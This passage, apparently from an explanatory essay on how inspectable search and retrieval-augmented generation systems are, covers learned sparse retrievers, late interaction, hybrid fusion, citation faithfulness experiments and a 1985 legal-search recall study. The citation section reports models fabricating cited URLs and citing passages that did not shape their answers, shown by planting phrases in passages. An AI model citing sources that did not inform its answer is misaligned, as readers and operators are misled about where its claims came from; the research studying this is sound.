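The choice of replacement signals can greatly affect the test's results. On the task with years, Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit. The test selected the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

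Geng and colleagues' own measure of which circuit is worse is open to the objection that it also replaces signals, using other prompts. Some disagreement between their measure and the faithfulness test in these comparisons is unsurprising, because theirs counts matching answers while the test measures how close the probabilities are. But when they restored some of the intact model's signals, the circuit that scored better on the test changed in 96 of 100 selected cases, which is harder to explain as a difference between measures.

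Geng and colleagues did not study rerankers, so their percentages don't apply to MiniLM, but the general problem does. In Vast and colleagues' experiment, for example, an intervention meant to cut off information left some of it in place. Lu and colleagues' ablation of 13 heads has a similar weakness, because every later layer then receives signals it would not normally get. Their regression is less open to this objection because it uses attention weights from the reranker as it normally runs. However, it shows only a correlation, so the case for the circuit depends on the two kinds of evidence together.

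### Rerankers that write out reasons

Some newer rerankers are language models that write out their reasoning before ranking passages. In one common design, the model receives the query and one passage. It writes a paragraph about whether the passage answers the query, then a verdict of "true" or "false", and the software uses the probability of "true" as the passage's score. Other versions receive several passages together and end their output with a ranked list.

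These rerankers are very different from MiniLM internally and may not use a similar circuit. Vast and colleagues cite a study in which Chowdhury and colleagues probed language models trained further for reranking. Probing trains a small separate model to predict a given quantity from a network's internal vectors. The probes could recover the number and share of query words in the passage, but apparently not BM25 scores. Probing can't show whether the ranking depends on the information it finds.

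Unlike an explanation produced after the fact, a reason the model writes before its verdict can affect the rank, because the model computes the verdict with the reason in its input. But the query and passage are also in the input, and the verdict can depend on them directly. In path-patching terms, there are two paths from the passage to the score, and a reader sees only the one that goes through the written reason.

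An experimenter can test how much a reranker's written reason affects its score by keeping the query and passage fixed and replacing the reason. Suppose a pharmacist's note scores 0.90 after the model writes that acetylsalicylic acid is another name for aspirin. If the experimenter substitutes a paragraph that calls it a different drug and the score falls to 0.20, the written reason had a large influence. If the score only falls to 0.88, it came almost entirely from something other than the written reason, even though the original reason was correct and convincing. The experimenter should also try a neutral paragraph of the same length, because a model may react to any unexpected text.

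A simpler test is to run the same model with its reasoning switched off. If the order of the results barely changes, the reasoning isn't needed for the ranking. It could still affect the ranking when it is present, because the model may be able to reach the same ranking in two ways.

A written reason may determine a passage's score without explaining its rank. When the model judges each passage separately, two passages might score 0.97 and 0.95, each with a paragraph concluding that it is relevant. Neither paragraph mentions the other passage, so they don't explain why one ranks higher. A reranker that receives the passages together can at least compare them in writing, and an experimenter can then test whether reversing the comparison reverses the order.

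A reader can also check the reason against the passage, which helps catch mistakes but doesn't show that the reason affected the ranking.

### What a resemblance to BM25 lets a person check

A user who knows that MiniLM weighs soft matches by rarity can predict some of its behavior. For the query "aspirin dosage", adding "aspirin" to a document should usually raise its score more than adding a common query word would. A tenth "aspirin" should add little, and "painkiller" may count as a partial match. The user can test each prediction by editing the document and rescoring it.

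With BM25, a person can calculate in advance how much adding "aspirin" would raise the score of the pharmacist's note. In MiniLM, "acetylsalicylic" may already count as a partial match, and the only way to find out how much it counts is to run the network. The heads in the ninth and tenth layers then mix the match signal for one query word into the others, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from "aspirin" and how much from "dosage".

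An engineer with access to the model can compute the circuit's prediction for a single document and compare it with the real score. If the prediction is 2.1 and the reranker gives 6.0, something outside the circuit raised the score, so an explanation based on matching words would be wrong for this document. If the two are close, the matches are a reasonable but not certain explanation. The engineer can check the final sum by hand, as with BM25, but its inputs are attention weights from 13 heads, which nobody can work out by counting words.

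None of this necessarily applies to another model. An operator who replaces MiniLM with MonoBERT-large may see almost the same nDCG but still have to investigate the new reranker from the beginning.

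## Neural retrievers designed to be readable

Some retrievers are designed to be easier to read than MiniLM, because their scores are sums of parts that already have names, such as words. How much a person can learn from the names varies a lot, since a neural network still sets the size of each part.

### Word weights from a language model

SPLADE is the best-known learned sparse retriever. It represents a text as one weight for each of the 30,522 words and word pieces in the vocabulary of BERT, the language model it starts from, and most of the weights are zero. The weights come from BERT's language-modelling head, the component that Ram and colleagues attached to DPR to read its embeddings as words. Unlike DPR, which doesn't use those words for ranking, SPLADE computes its scores entirely from the word weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits SPLADE with "the best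 of both worlds", meaning the fast index of BM25 and a dense retriever's ability to match synonyms.

At each token of a text, the head gives every vocabulary word a raw score. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw score of word $j$ at token $i$, then the word's weight in the text and the score of a document $d$ for a query $q$, as *CASPER* (2025) sets them out, are

$$w_j = \max_i\, \ln\bigl(1 + \max(0,\, s_{ij})\bigr), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_j w^{(q)}_j\, w^{(d)}_j$$

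Suppose the head gives "aspirin" raw scores of 2.3, 0.9 and −1.5 at three tokens of the pharmacist's note on "acetylsalicylic acid dose". The highest is 2.3, so the weight is ln(1 + 2.3), or about 1.2, even though the note never uses the word. The logarithm keeps one very high raw score from dominating, much as $k_1$ limits the effect of repetition in BM25.

With invented weights, the note's score for "aspirin dosage" might look like this:

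| Word | Weight in the query | Weight in the note | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.88 |
| dosage | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| dose | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.00 |
| drug | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| , (comma) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 8.78, whereas BM25 gave the note a score of 0. The query and the note have no words in common, so the network must have added each matching word to the query, the note or both. The weights fit in an inverted index, and a person can check the sum by hand. An operator can predict that deleting the comma from the index will lower the score to exactly 8.48. The effect of deleting a word from the note itself is harder to predict, because the encoder would then recompute all the weights.

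The reasons for the weights stay hidden. Because the formula takes a maximum, an engineer can find which token in the note gave "aspirin" its weight, but that token's vector already contains context from the other tokens. Users also cannot tell in advance which words SPLADE will add, an objection Tay raises. The practical way to find out is to run the model, for example in the *Sparse Encoder Playground*, an online demonstration that was made for a 2026 tutorial and displays the weights for any text. The lists of weighted words can also be long. *SPRINT* (2023), which presents a toolkit for testing sparse retrievers, reports an average of about 112 words with nonzero weights per query on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

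### Senseless weights

Some of the words SPLADE adds have no obvious connection to the text. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin, 2021) lists the weights that SPLADEv2 gave the query "androgen receptor define". The model added 21 tokens to the original four. Several were sensible, such as "hormone" (179) and "definition" (162), but it also added "is" (70), "the" (56) and a comma (68). The comma received more weight than "define" (59), a word from the query.

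These weights also make search slow, because nearly every document contains them. In the same experiments, the search library Lucene took 2,140 milliseconds per query with SPLADEv2 and 40 with BM25, not counting the time to compute the query's weights. Its index took up 4,987 megabytes with SPLADEv2 and 661 with BM25. A faster research engine took 220 milliseconds per query with SPLADEv2 and 8 with BM25.

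Porco, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *An Alternative to FLOPS Regularization to Effectively Productionize SPLADE-Doc*, studied a lighter version of SPLADE that weights only the documents and leaves the query unchanged. Its score is the sum of the document's weights for the query words, which makes it even easier to read. For a passage about the burden of disease, the highest weights were 6.18 for "what" and 5.5 for "is", ahead of 3.89 for "disease" and 3.72 for "burden". If a user searched for "what is disease burden", the two function words would supply about 61% of the score. These words may still be useful, since "definition" and "mean" also had high weights, and together they could indicate that the passage answers a request for a definition. But a reader can only guess at this from the score.

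SPLADE's training already includes a penalty meant to keep the weights sparse. It averages each word's weight over a batch of texts and squares the result. In a batch of ten texts, a word with a weight of 1 in every text adds 1 to the penalty, while ten words that each have a weight of 1 in a single text add only 0.1 in total. This should discourage common words, but in the lighter model one token still appeared in 95.8% of the passages. Porco and colleagues therefore raised the penalty for words that occur in many documents. The new model dropped "what" and "is" from the passage's 20 highest weights but kept "who", because the passage mentions the World Health Organization. Average search time fell from 922 to 161 milliseconds, and to 88 when they kept only the 150 highest weights per passage, compared with 69 for BM25.

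Even the sensible-looking words may not mean what they appear to mean. In *Exploring the Representation Power of SPLADE Models*, Mackenzie, Zhuang and Zuccon (2023) retrained SPLADEv2 to describe texts using only 150 stopwords, such as "is" and "the". It still reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.208 over the top ten results on MS MARCO, above BM25's 0.187, though it did worse than BM25 on two smaller sets of queries. With 150 random words it reached 0.234, and with 768 invented tokens 0.291. Training can therefore attach useful information to arbitrary labels, and a coordinate called "the" may work much like a coordinate of a dense embedding. The ordinary model didn't seem to need its stopwords, though, since a version trained without them scored 0.357, compared with 0.355 for the original.

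SPLADE-v3, a more recent model, does depend on odd words. In *Understanding Wacky Weights*, Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026) count an added word as wacky if it is rare in the documents that the query retrieves, or common everywhere. They compared removing the wackiest words from SPLADE's queries with removing the same number of added words at random. For SPLADE-v2, there was no clear difference between the two on MS MARCO. For SPLADE-v3, removing many wacky words harmed the results considerably more than random removal did. The harm was greatest in the top ten results and almost absent in the top 1,000, which suggests that the model uses these words to order the best candidates.

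On nine of ten other collections, removing the wacky words did no more harm than removing words at random, so Polyakov and colleagues suspect that the wacky words mainly reflect peculiarities of the training data. Many are first names and surnames, such as "edmund" and "janet". In an informal check, "Pedro" seemed to stand for Latin American topics. A model trained on Natural Questions instead used Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic characters, although the questions are in English.

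Their measure can wrongly count a synonym as wacky, as it would with "acetylsalicylic" if every document retrieved for "aspirin" used only that name. Still, the measure is useful for comparing training methods. Replacing the usual penalty with one on the total weight in each text reduced the wackiness and lowered the mean reciprocal rank only from 0.342 to 0.338. Unlike the usual penalty, the new one does not fall when the model moves weight to rarely used words, which may be why the model puts less weight on them.

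### Late interaction

ColBERT keeps an embedding for every token and compares the query with the document only at the end. For each query token, it finds the most similar document token, then adds up these best matches:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

The toy encoder in the discussion of word pairs gave the query token "aspirin" similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0 with "acetylsalicylic", "acid" and "dose". For "dosage" they were 0.1, −0.1 and 0.8. A retriever that first adds the token vectors together scores the note at 1.9, the total of all six numbers. Late interaction keeps the best number for each query token:

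$$0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$$

A ColBERT score can be explained completely by listing one matched pair per query token, because the formula discards all other pairs. In this example, the score is the sum of two matches, "aspirin" with "acetylsalicylic" and "dosage" with "dose". For a single-vector model, Möller and colleagues needed at least 78% of the word pairs to account for a score reliably.

A person can also work out some consequences of the formula. If the token vectors stayed fixed, a second "dose" would add nothing to the note's score, so ColBERT would violate the axiom that more occurrences of a term should raise the score. Adding an irrelevant paragraph could also never lower the score. Neither rule holds exactly in the real model, because each added word changes the vectors of its neighbours.

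Readers still can't see why two tokens have a similarity of 0.9. Opitz and colleagues caution that context has already mixed the tokens, so "acetylsalicylic" may match partly because of the words around it. Tay summarises two studies that give a rough idea of the pattern. ColBERT relies on exact matches mostly for rarer words, while common words match more loosely and depend more on context. When researchers allowed only one kind of match, exact matches preserved more of the ranking quality than matches in meaning.

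A retriever whose matches are readable can still rank documents badly. ColBERT did badly in the combined test by Fayyaz and colleagues, but an engineer could see which words had matched, which would not be possible from a single-vector score.

The main drawback of storing one embedding per token is the extra storage and computing time. DPR's collection of 21 million passages needs 21 million embeddings, while one per token would require more than two billion. Comparing a query of ten tokens with a passage of 100 takes 1,000 dot products instead of one. According to Tay, later versions of ColBERT mostly consist of technical tricks to reduce storage and computing time.

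### Coordinates that answer questions

In another approach, each coordinate of an embedding is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text. For the questions "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it describe research?", a text about an exercise study would have the embedding (1, 0, 1). The similarity of two texts then depends on which answers they share.

The difficulty is finding enough good questions without producing more than anyone can read. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) divided 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters by similarity, then repeatedly split each cluster into five until they had four levels. At every level, a language model wrote questions whose answer should be "yes" for texts in one cluster and "no" for texts in other clusters. The second level had 861 questions after near-duplicates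 were removed, and the fourth had 13,914.

To explain a match, their software lists the questions whose answer is "yes" for both texts, then replaces each with a more general one from the level above. This shortens the list, but a specific question doesn't always imply the general one that replaces it. For many pairs of levels, a separate language model judged that a little over two thirds did.

The answers are less transparent than the questions. The system first computes an ordinary dense embedding of the text, and a small network for each of the 13,914 questions then predicts the answer from that embedding, without reading the text itself. A person can read the answers and check them against the text, but the opaque embedding still determines them all.

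One example compares the query "what level is blood pressure too low" with a passage that discusses readings of 90/60. The system answered "yes" for both to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?", an odd conclusion about a seven-word query. The most relevant question in the example is about accepted blood pressure thresholds, but the system answered "no" for the query and "yes" for the passage. The general questions that summarise the match concern "enhancing understanding or skills" and "physical or anatomical concepts", which would fit thousands of other medical passages equally well.

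This lack of detail hurts search performance. Over six retrieval collections, the average nDCG for the top ten results was 31.6% with the fourth level's questions and 27.3% with the third's, compared with 43.2% for BM25 and 58.0% for OpenAI's dense embeddings. On SciFact, the fourth level scored 25.4% and BM25 68.7%. The method did much better at rating how similar two sentences are, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.86 for the best dense model. Broad questions are probably enough to show that two sentences share a subject, but search often depends on a name or a number that no question mentions.

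### IMRNNs and the words behind an adjustment

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *IMRNNs*, leave the dense retriever unchanged and add an adapter, a small network that adjusts its embeddings for each query. The adapter shortens a document embedding $d$ with a matrix $P$, then applies a matrix $W_q$ and a vector $b_q$ that it computes from the query:

$$d' = W_q P d + b_q, \qquad \Delta = d' - P d$$

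A second part of the adapter adjusts the query using an average over the documents, and the new score is the cosine of the two adjusted embeddings. To explain the adjustment $\Delta$, the software converts it back to the original number of dimensions and lists the vocabulary words whose embeddings align with it most strongly.

For the query "What currency is used in Mexico?", the words for a relevant passage were "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico". The passage's similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87, while that of an irrelevant page about weather fell from 0.39 to 0.05. The gap grew from 0.55 to 0.82.

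Saxena and colleagues claim that the words "are not post-hoc explanations" because they correspond directly to the calculation that changed the ranking. This is true of $\Delta$, which a person can inspect and which determines the new embedding, but not of the words. The software computes the score without them, so skipping the step that finds them would not change the ranking.

If we rotate every embedding that the retriever produces and adjust $P$ to undo the rotation, the shortened embeddings, $\Delta$ and all the scores stay the same, but the converted adjustment points in a different direction. For example, a 90-degree rotation could turn it from (1, 0), where "peso" is, to (0, 1), where "ridges" is, and the explanation would change from "peso" to "ridges". Like DPR's vocabulary projections, the words depend on axes that the scores do not determine, so they are an explanation after the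 fact.

The words also explain only the adapter's adjustment. Most of the Mexican passage's similarity existed before that adjustment, and the words don't explain it.

Such an explanation could still be faithful, but the evidence is a few examples in which the words look relevant. Even these examples include "Airport" for the passage about pesos and "Ridges" for the query, both of which the paper omits when it discusses the first example. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are noisy and often need filtering. A better test would move the document's embedding only along the direction of "peso" and check whether the document's rank changes as the explanation implies.

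The adapter seems to improve retrieval. With e5-large, average nDCG over three general collections rose from 0.70 to 0.74. Both figures are far higher than usual for these collections, so the improvement is more informative than the scores themselves. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of documents, and the paper warns that this may limit use on collections of more than ten million.

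### Hybrid search

Many operators simply run BM25 and a dense retriever side by side and merge the lists. Their scores are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the ranks:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{k + r_{\text{BM25}}(d)} + \frac{1}{k + r_{\text{dense}}(d)}$$

Here $r$ is the document's rank in each list, and $k$ is usually 60. A document that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. In the medical library, the results for "aspirin dosage" might be:

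| Document | BM25 rank | Dense rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review article | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| Patient leaflet | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311 |
| Pharmacist's note | none | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

Anyone can check this arithmetic and trace the BM25 ranks back to word counts. But BM25, the part of the score that a person can explain here, puts the leaflet ahead of the review. The final ranking reverses that order only because the dense retriever ranked the review third and the leaflet eighth, and there is no readable reason for those ranks.

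Fusion also discards some of the information that BM25 makes visible. The leaflet's BM25 score was 9.53 and the review's was 3.26, but ranking first adds less than 0.0003 more to the fused score than ranking second, however large the lead. Vocabulary mismatch also still hurts. A document ranked 60th in both lists would score 2/120, or 0.0167, and beat the pharmacist's note, even though the dense retriever ranked the note first.

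### What readability costs in accuracy

For learned sparse retrieval, the cost now looks small on the data it trains on. These are mean reciprocal ranks over the top ten results on MS MARCO:

| System | MRR | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.184 | Porco and colleagues |
| BM25 with predicted queries added to each passage | 0.275 | Polyakov and colleagues |
| Lighter SPLADE, common words penalised, 150 weights kept | 0.297 | Porco and colleagues |
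| Lighter SPLADE | 0.322 | Porco and colleagues |
| SPLADE-v2 | 0.340 | Polyakov and colleagues |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.403 | Polyakov and colleagues |
| SimLM, a dense retriever | 0.411 | Park and colleagues |

SPLADE-v3 comes within 0.008 of SimLM, though the two figures are from separate studies. The 2023 experiments with restricted vocabularies allow a cleaner comparison because the dense retriever and SPLADEv2 started from the same language model and used the same training settings. The dense retriever scored 0.359 and SPLADEv2 scored 0.355. None of these comparisons includes embedding models built on large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, so the gap to the strongest dense retrievers may be wider.

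The method in the second row of the table uses a neural network to write queries that each passage might answer. The operator adds these queries to the passage, and BM25 scores the expanded text. A person can read the added queries and check every part of the score. In the 2021 timings with Lucene, this method took 63 milliseconds per query, compared with 40 for BM25 alone and 2,140 for SPLADEv2.

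Results are less consistent on collections that a model was not trained on. *Approximate Cluster-Based Sparse Document Retrieval with Segmented Maximum Term Weights* (2024) reports an average nDCG of 0.501 for a full SPLADE model on 13 such collections. On the same collections, Porco and colleagues' figures average 0.437 for BM25 and 0.388 for the lighter SPLADE with the stronger penalty on common words. BM25 beat that model on nine of the 13, so an operator with an unusual collection could lose both accuracy and readability by adopting it.

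## Whether retrieval makes the whole system inspectable

The usual claim that RAG makes an AI system inspectable invites an obvious objection:

1. RAG is inspectable because people can read its sources, which is impossible when a language model answers from memory.
2. The retriever decides which sources appear.
3. Nobody can read a dense retriever's reasons for its decision.
4. So part of the opacity has moved from the generator to the search stage.

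The objection is mostly right about the search stage, but it gives the generator too much credit.

### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

Sometimes the cited source does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even systems with retrieval fabricated 3% to 13% of the URLs they cited. A system can avoid this by having the model cite numbered passages and letting ordinary software supply the links. The passage may still not support the answer's claim. Dassen (2026), in *FACTUM*, notes that models can misrepresent or contradict accurate passages they have been given.

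A reader can catch both faults by opening the source. It is much harder to notice when a cited passage supports the answer but had no effect on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally affected the statement. A model can answer "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital using only what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

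They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere built for RAG. For each question, BM25 fetched 30 Wikipedia passages, ColBERT reranked them, and the model received the top five. The researchers took a short phrase from the model's answer that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and ran the model again. The phrase added no new information, so if the citation moved to the altered passage, the model had probably cited that passage because the words matched.

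The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it came from a random document, 57% if it was a relevant passage that the model had previously ignored, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The experiment measured how often one model's citations moved after someone planted phrases in the passages to attract them. Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the number as a rate for current RAG systems. The experiment doesn't establish that rate, because it tested only one model and ordinary collections don't contain planted phrases, although many of their passages will happen to share words with an answer.

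Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still among its five passages.

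When they inserted four words into a passage that the model had ignored, the citation moved for 14.0% of the cited sentences on Natural Questions. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other question sets based on Wikipedia, and only 2.9% on one based on web pages. These results suggest that the problem varies a lot with the material, but they aren't directly comparable with the 57% because the model, the choice of words and the scoring all differed.

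The controls also showed how this kind of test can mislead. When the model had already cited a passage elsewhere in its answer, it cited the altered version 79% to 90% of the time. That rate is not alarming, because the model had cited all of these passages before the planting. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so their 55% is harder to interpret than their 57%.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered passage does contain the planted words of the answer. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. It hardly fits the Joker case, since "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role.

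The study also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two cited about as faithfully as the original model, and the third did slightly worse on the web pages. The rewards didn't depend on citations, so there was no particular reason to expect an improvement. BM25 retrieved all the passages in this study, so a retriever with readable scores doesn't prevent unfaithful citations.

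van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for the parts that decide whether to add a citation. They ran it on simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a one-sentence document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they used activation patching to copy internal values from one run to the other. The word "Uganda" in the question turned out to be important. Its text is the same in both runs, but changing its internal values could restore or remove the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one that also occurs in the document, and this mark contributes to the later decision to cite.

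Making the responsible parts 1.2 times as strong restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Citing therefore seems partly separate from producing the answer. The evidence comes from very short documents and questions that all follow one template, and van Dort and Heuss identified which parts matter but did not trace the connections between them.

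Another way to test a citation is to remove the cited passage, as *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes. If a compliance assistant cites a paragraph of a regulation for its ruling, the citation passes only if removing the paragraph changes the ruling. This test is sensible when only one source supports the answer, but poor when several sources give the same information. If two leaflets give the same aspirin dose, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both citations fail even if the model got the dose from the leaflets.

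A reader who only wants to know whether the dose is right may not care where the model got it, as long as the leaflet confirms it. Faithfulness matters more to the operator. If a hospital corrects the dose in its leaflet, a system that relies on the leaflet will give the new dose, but one that answers from memory may still give the old one. The operator can easily check which kind of system it has by changing a fact in a test copy of the collection.

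### How much the retriever decides

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) combined a language model with a neural retriever and a dense index of Wikipedia, so a learned model already chose the sources in the design that gave RAG its name. That choice has a large effect on the answer. On a benchmark of 553,000 question-and-answer pairs described by Saha and colleagues, several families of language models tended to favour supplied text over what they had learned in training. A model can therefore rely heavily on its passages and still cite the wrong one.

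The retriever is only one of the components that determine what a reader sees. After chunking and reranking, the generator selects which of the remaining passages to cite. Command R+ does this in explicit steps, first predicting which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writing the answer. A passage can influence the answer without being cited.

Tests with paired documents and sparse autoencoders reveal some of what a dense retriever tends to do, so the claim that nobody can read its reasons is also slightly too strong. These methods do not yet reliably explain why it returned a particular result.

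In a language model without search, the selection of facts for an answer happens entirely inside the model. RAG moves much of that selection outside the generator. But the experiments on citations show that the generator is still opaque, and RAG adds a second opaque component, the dense retriever, so it is a little misleading to say that opacity has moved.

Retrieval still makes the system easier to inspect, because people can read the passages that the retriever gives the generator. An engineer can save them, replace the dense retriever with BM25 to see whether the answer changes, or give the generator passages chosen by hand. Facts stored in a model's parameters can't be inspected or changed as easily.

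### What the citations leave out

A reader might want to know which passages the generator was given, why the retriever chose them, and what it left out. These questions are easy to confuse, and a list of citations helps answer only the first.

Any system can record what the generator was given, whether the retriever is BM25 or a neural network. A careful operator would also show the retrieved passages that the answer doesn't cite.

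A person can see why BM25 chose a passage, but can see little of why a dense retriever did. For someone checking an answer, though, a bad reason does limited harm if the passage is good. If a retriever ranked an aspirin leaflet first only because it was short, the reader can still see whether the leaflet gives the dose.

An omission can do much more harm. Suppose the medical library contains a leaflet and a review article that both say patients on a certain drug may take aspirin, and a newer safety notice that warns against the combination. The retriever fetches the first two but not the notice. The generator writes that the combination is safe and cites both sources. The citations are correct and may well be faithful. A reader who opens them will find that they agree with the answer and will probably trust it more.

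A reader can find an irrelevant or misquoted passage by checking the sources, but the missing notice appears in neither the answer nor its citations, so the reader has no reason to look for it. Omission is therefore the most important of the three questions, and the one that reading the sources helps least to answer.

As Chandna and Sen complained, research on explanations has mostly overlooked documents that a search fails to return. EXS, a search system that uses LIME to explain its results, covers why a document is relevant, why it ranks above another, and how the ranker interpreted the query. The review of RAG by Saha and colleagues covers which parts of the passages shaped an answer and whether the answer came from the passages or the model's memory, but not why the retriever chose those passages or what it missed. Saha and colleagues also describe a user study in which people often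 failed to recognise misleading explanations of an answer's limitations, so a standard warning that other sources may exist might not help much.

A readable search rule can help people work out what a search may have missed. Someone who knows that a Boolean search for "aspirin" rejects documents without the word can think of other words a relevant document might use. This works less well for BM25 with a cut-off after five passages, because many rejected documents contain the search words and merely score lower. It doesn't work at all for a dense retriever. Even with keyword search, an experiment from 1985 shows that people may benefit little from knowing the rule.

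### A readable search that missed most of the documents

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The lawyers searched a collection of just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) with IBM's STAIRS. It found documents containing specified words or Boolean combinations of words, so anyone could see why a document had appeared.

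The two lawyers made 51 requests for information, which two paralegals familiar with the case turned into queries. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. They could ask for as many revisions to the queries as they liked, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

For the 40 requests the researchers measured, average recall was 20%. The best search found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the worst found 2.8%. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers looked for missed documents only in parts of the collection.

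The lawyers had little reason to suspect this. On average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they had no way of seeing the documents they did not receive. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers had assumed that mostly relevant results were also complete. In the searches that the lawyers accepted without revision, an average of 85.4% of the results were relevant, but the difference was not statistically significant. The low recall was not clearly the paralegals' fault either. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves, average recall was 15.2% instead of 10.7%, which could also have been chance.

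The main cause was vocabulary. One request concerned an accident, and the queries used that word along with several names. People critical of what had happened wrote "accident", but those who might be to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". One set of minutes began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Another search used the key phrase "trap correction", but the researchers found other documents that called the same thing "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours of searching only because they had run out of time.

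In principle, some combination of words would have retrieved every relevant document. Blair and Maron compare blaming the searchers for not finding it to selling someone a combination lock and telling them that finding the combination is their problem.

The result doesn't transfer directly to BM25, which doesn't require a document to contain every query word. STAIRS searches often required several words at once, and each requirement excluded more relevant documents. If a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, a query that requires five words finds about 2.8% of the relevant documents ($0.7^{10}$). Salton (1986) also suggested that better weighting of words might have improved STAIRS, but no weighting can help with minutes that contain none of the query's words.

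A dense retriever might well have matched "accident" with "unfortunate situation". It is much less likely to have matched "air truck" with "trap correction", because these were private names for the same thing that no general training text would explain. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on that collection, so the study is evidence against trusting readable keywords but doesn't show that dense retrieval would have done better.

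The lawyers could have explained why any document was on their list and why any missing document they were shown was not, but they still didn't know that four fifths of the relevant documents were missing. Readable queries became useful only after someone had found the missing documents by other means. For one request, the researchers could then add 26 words and phrases to the original three. An engineer who finds a document that a dense retriever missed has no comparably simple fix.

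In some newer systems, a language model writes the keyword query, which makes the choice of words harder to explain. A user can read the query and check the BM25 scores, but the model's reason for including "accident" and omitting "incident" is as opaque as its other decisions. The user can at least notice the omission and add the word.

### Auditing by sampling

An operator can estimate how much a search missed without understanding any of its scores, by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. If a share $p$ of the rejected documents is relevant, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

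$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a search rejected 100,000 documents and a random sample of 300 of them includes nothing relevant, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the search missed no more than about 1,000 relevant documents, or 1% of those rejected. If three of the 300 are relevant, the best estimate is 1,000 missed documents, and the upper limit rises to about 2,600.

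The method works equally well for BM25, a dense retriever or a paralegal, since it uses only the final decision to keep or reject each document. Reviewers shouldn't know which documents the search rejected, as this could influence their judgement. Blair and Maron took this precaution, and also gave the lawyers some documents more than once. The lawyers' judgements were almost perfectly consistent.

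A search can have low recall even if the sample is clean. If it missed 1,000 relevant documents, its recall is 90% if it found 9,000 but about 17% if it found only 200, and the sample of 300 looks the same in both cases. To show that a search with 200 relevant results met the lawyers' 75% standard, the operator would have to rule out more than about 67 missed documents in 100,000, which takes a clean sample of roughly 4,500.

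Blair and Maron faced this difficulty because, for most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant. They drew random samples only from parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents. Sampling this way finds more missed documents for the same effort, but it cannot show how many there are elsewhere.

Sampling also measures how many documents were missed, not how important they are. In the safety notice example, one document reverses the answer. If it is the only such document among 100,000 rejected ones, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

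For RAG, reviewers should look for rejected passages that would have changed the answer. If a collection has 60 relevant passages and the system passes five to the generator, it rejects the other 55, but most of them may only repeat the first five. No operator will read 300 passages for every question, but an operator could apply the same arithmetic to 300 past questions drawn at random. Someone would search thoroughly for contrary evidence on each, using other keywords, a second retriever and queries that assume the opposite answer. If this finds nothing that would change any of the 300 answers, at most about 1% of answers have an omission that such a search can find. This estimate excludes omissions that the second search would also miss.

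A language model could read far more documents than a person, but its mistakes weaken the guarantee. If it recognises only 80% of relevant documents, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.2% instead of 1%. The operator would need human judgements on some documents to measure that recognition rate.

### What fields with duties of disclosure ask for

Anand and colleagues write that expert users in law, medicine, journalism and patent search need "control, agency, and lineage of the search results". Different professions ask for quite different things, and a dense retriever can meet some of these demands better than others.

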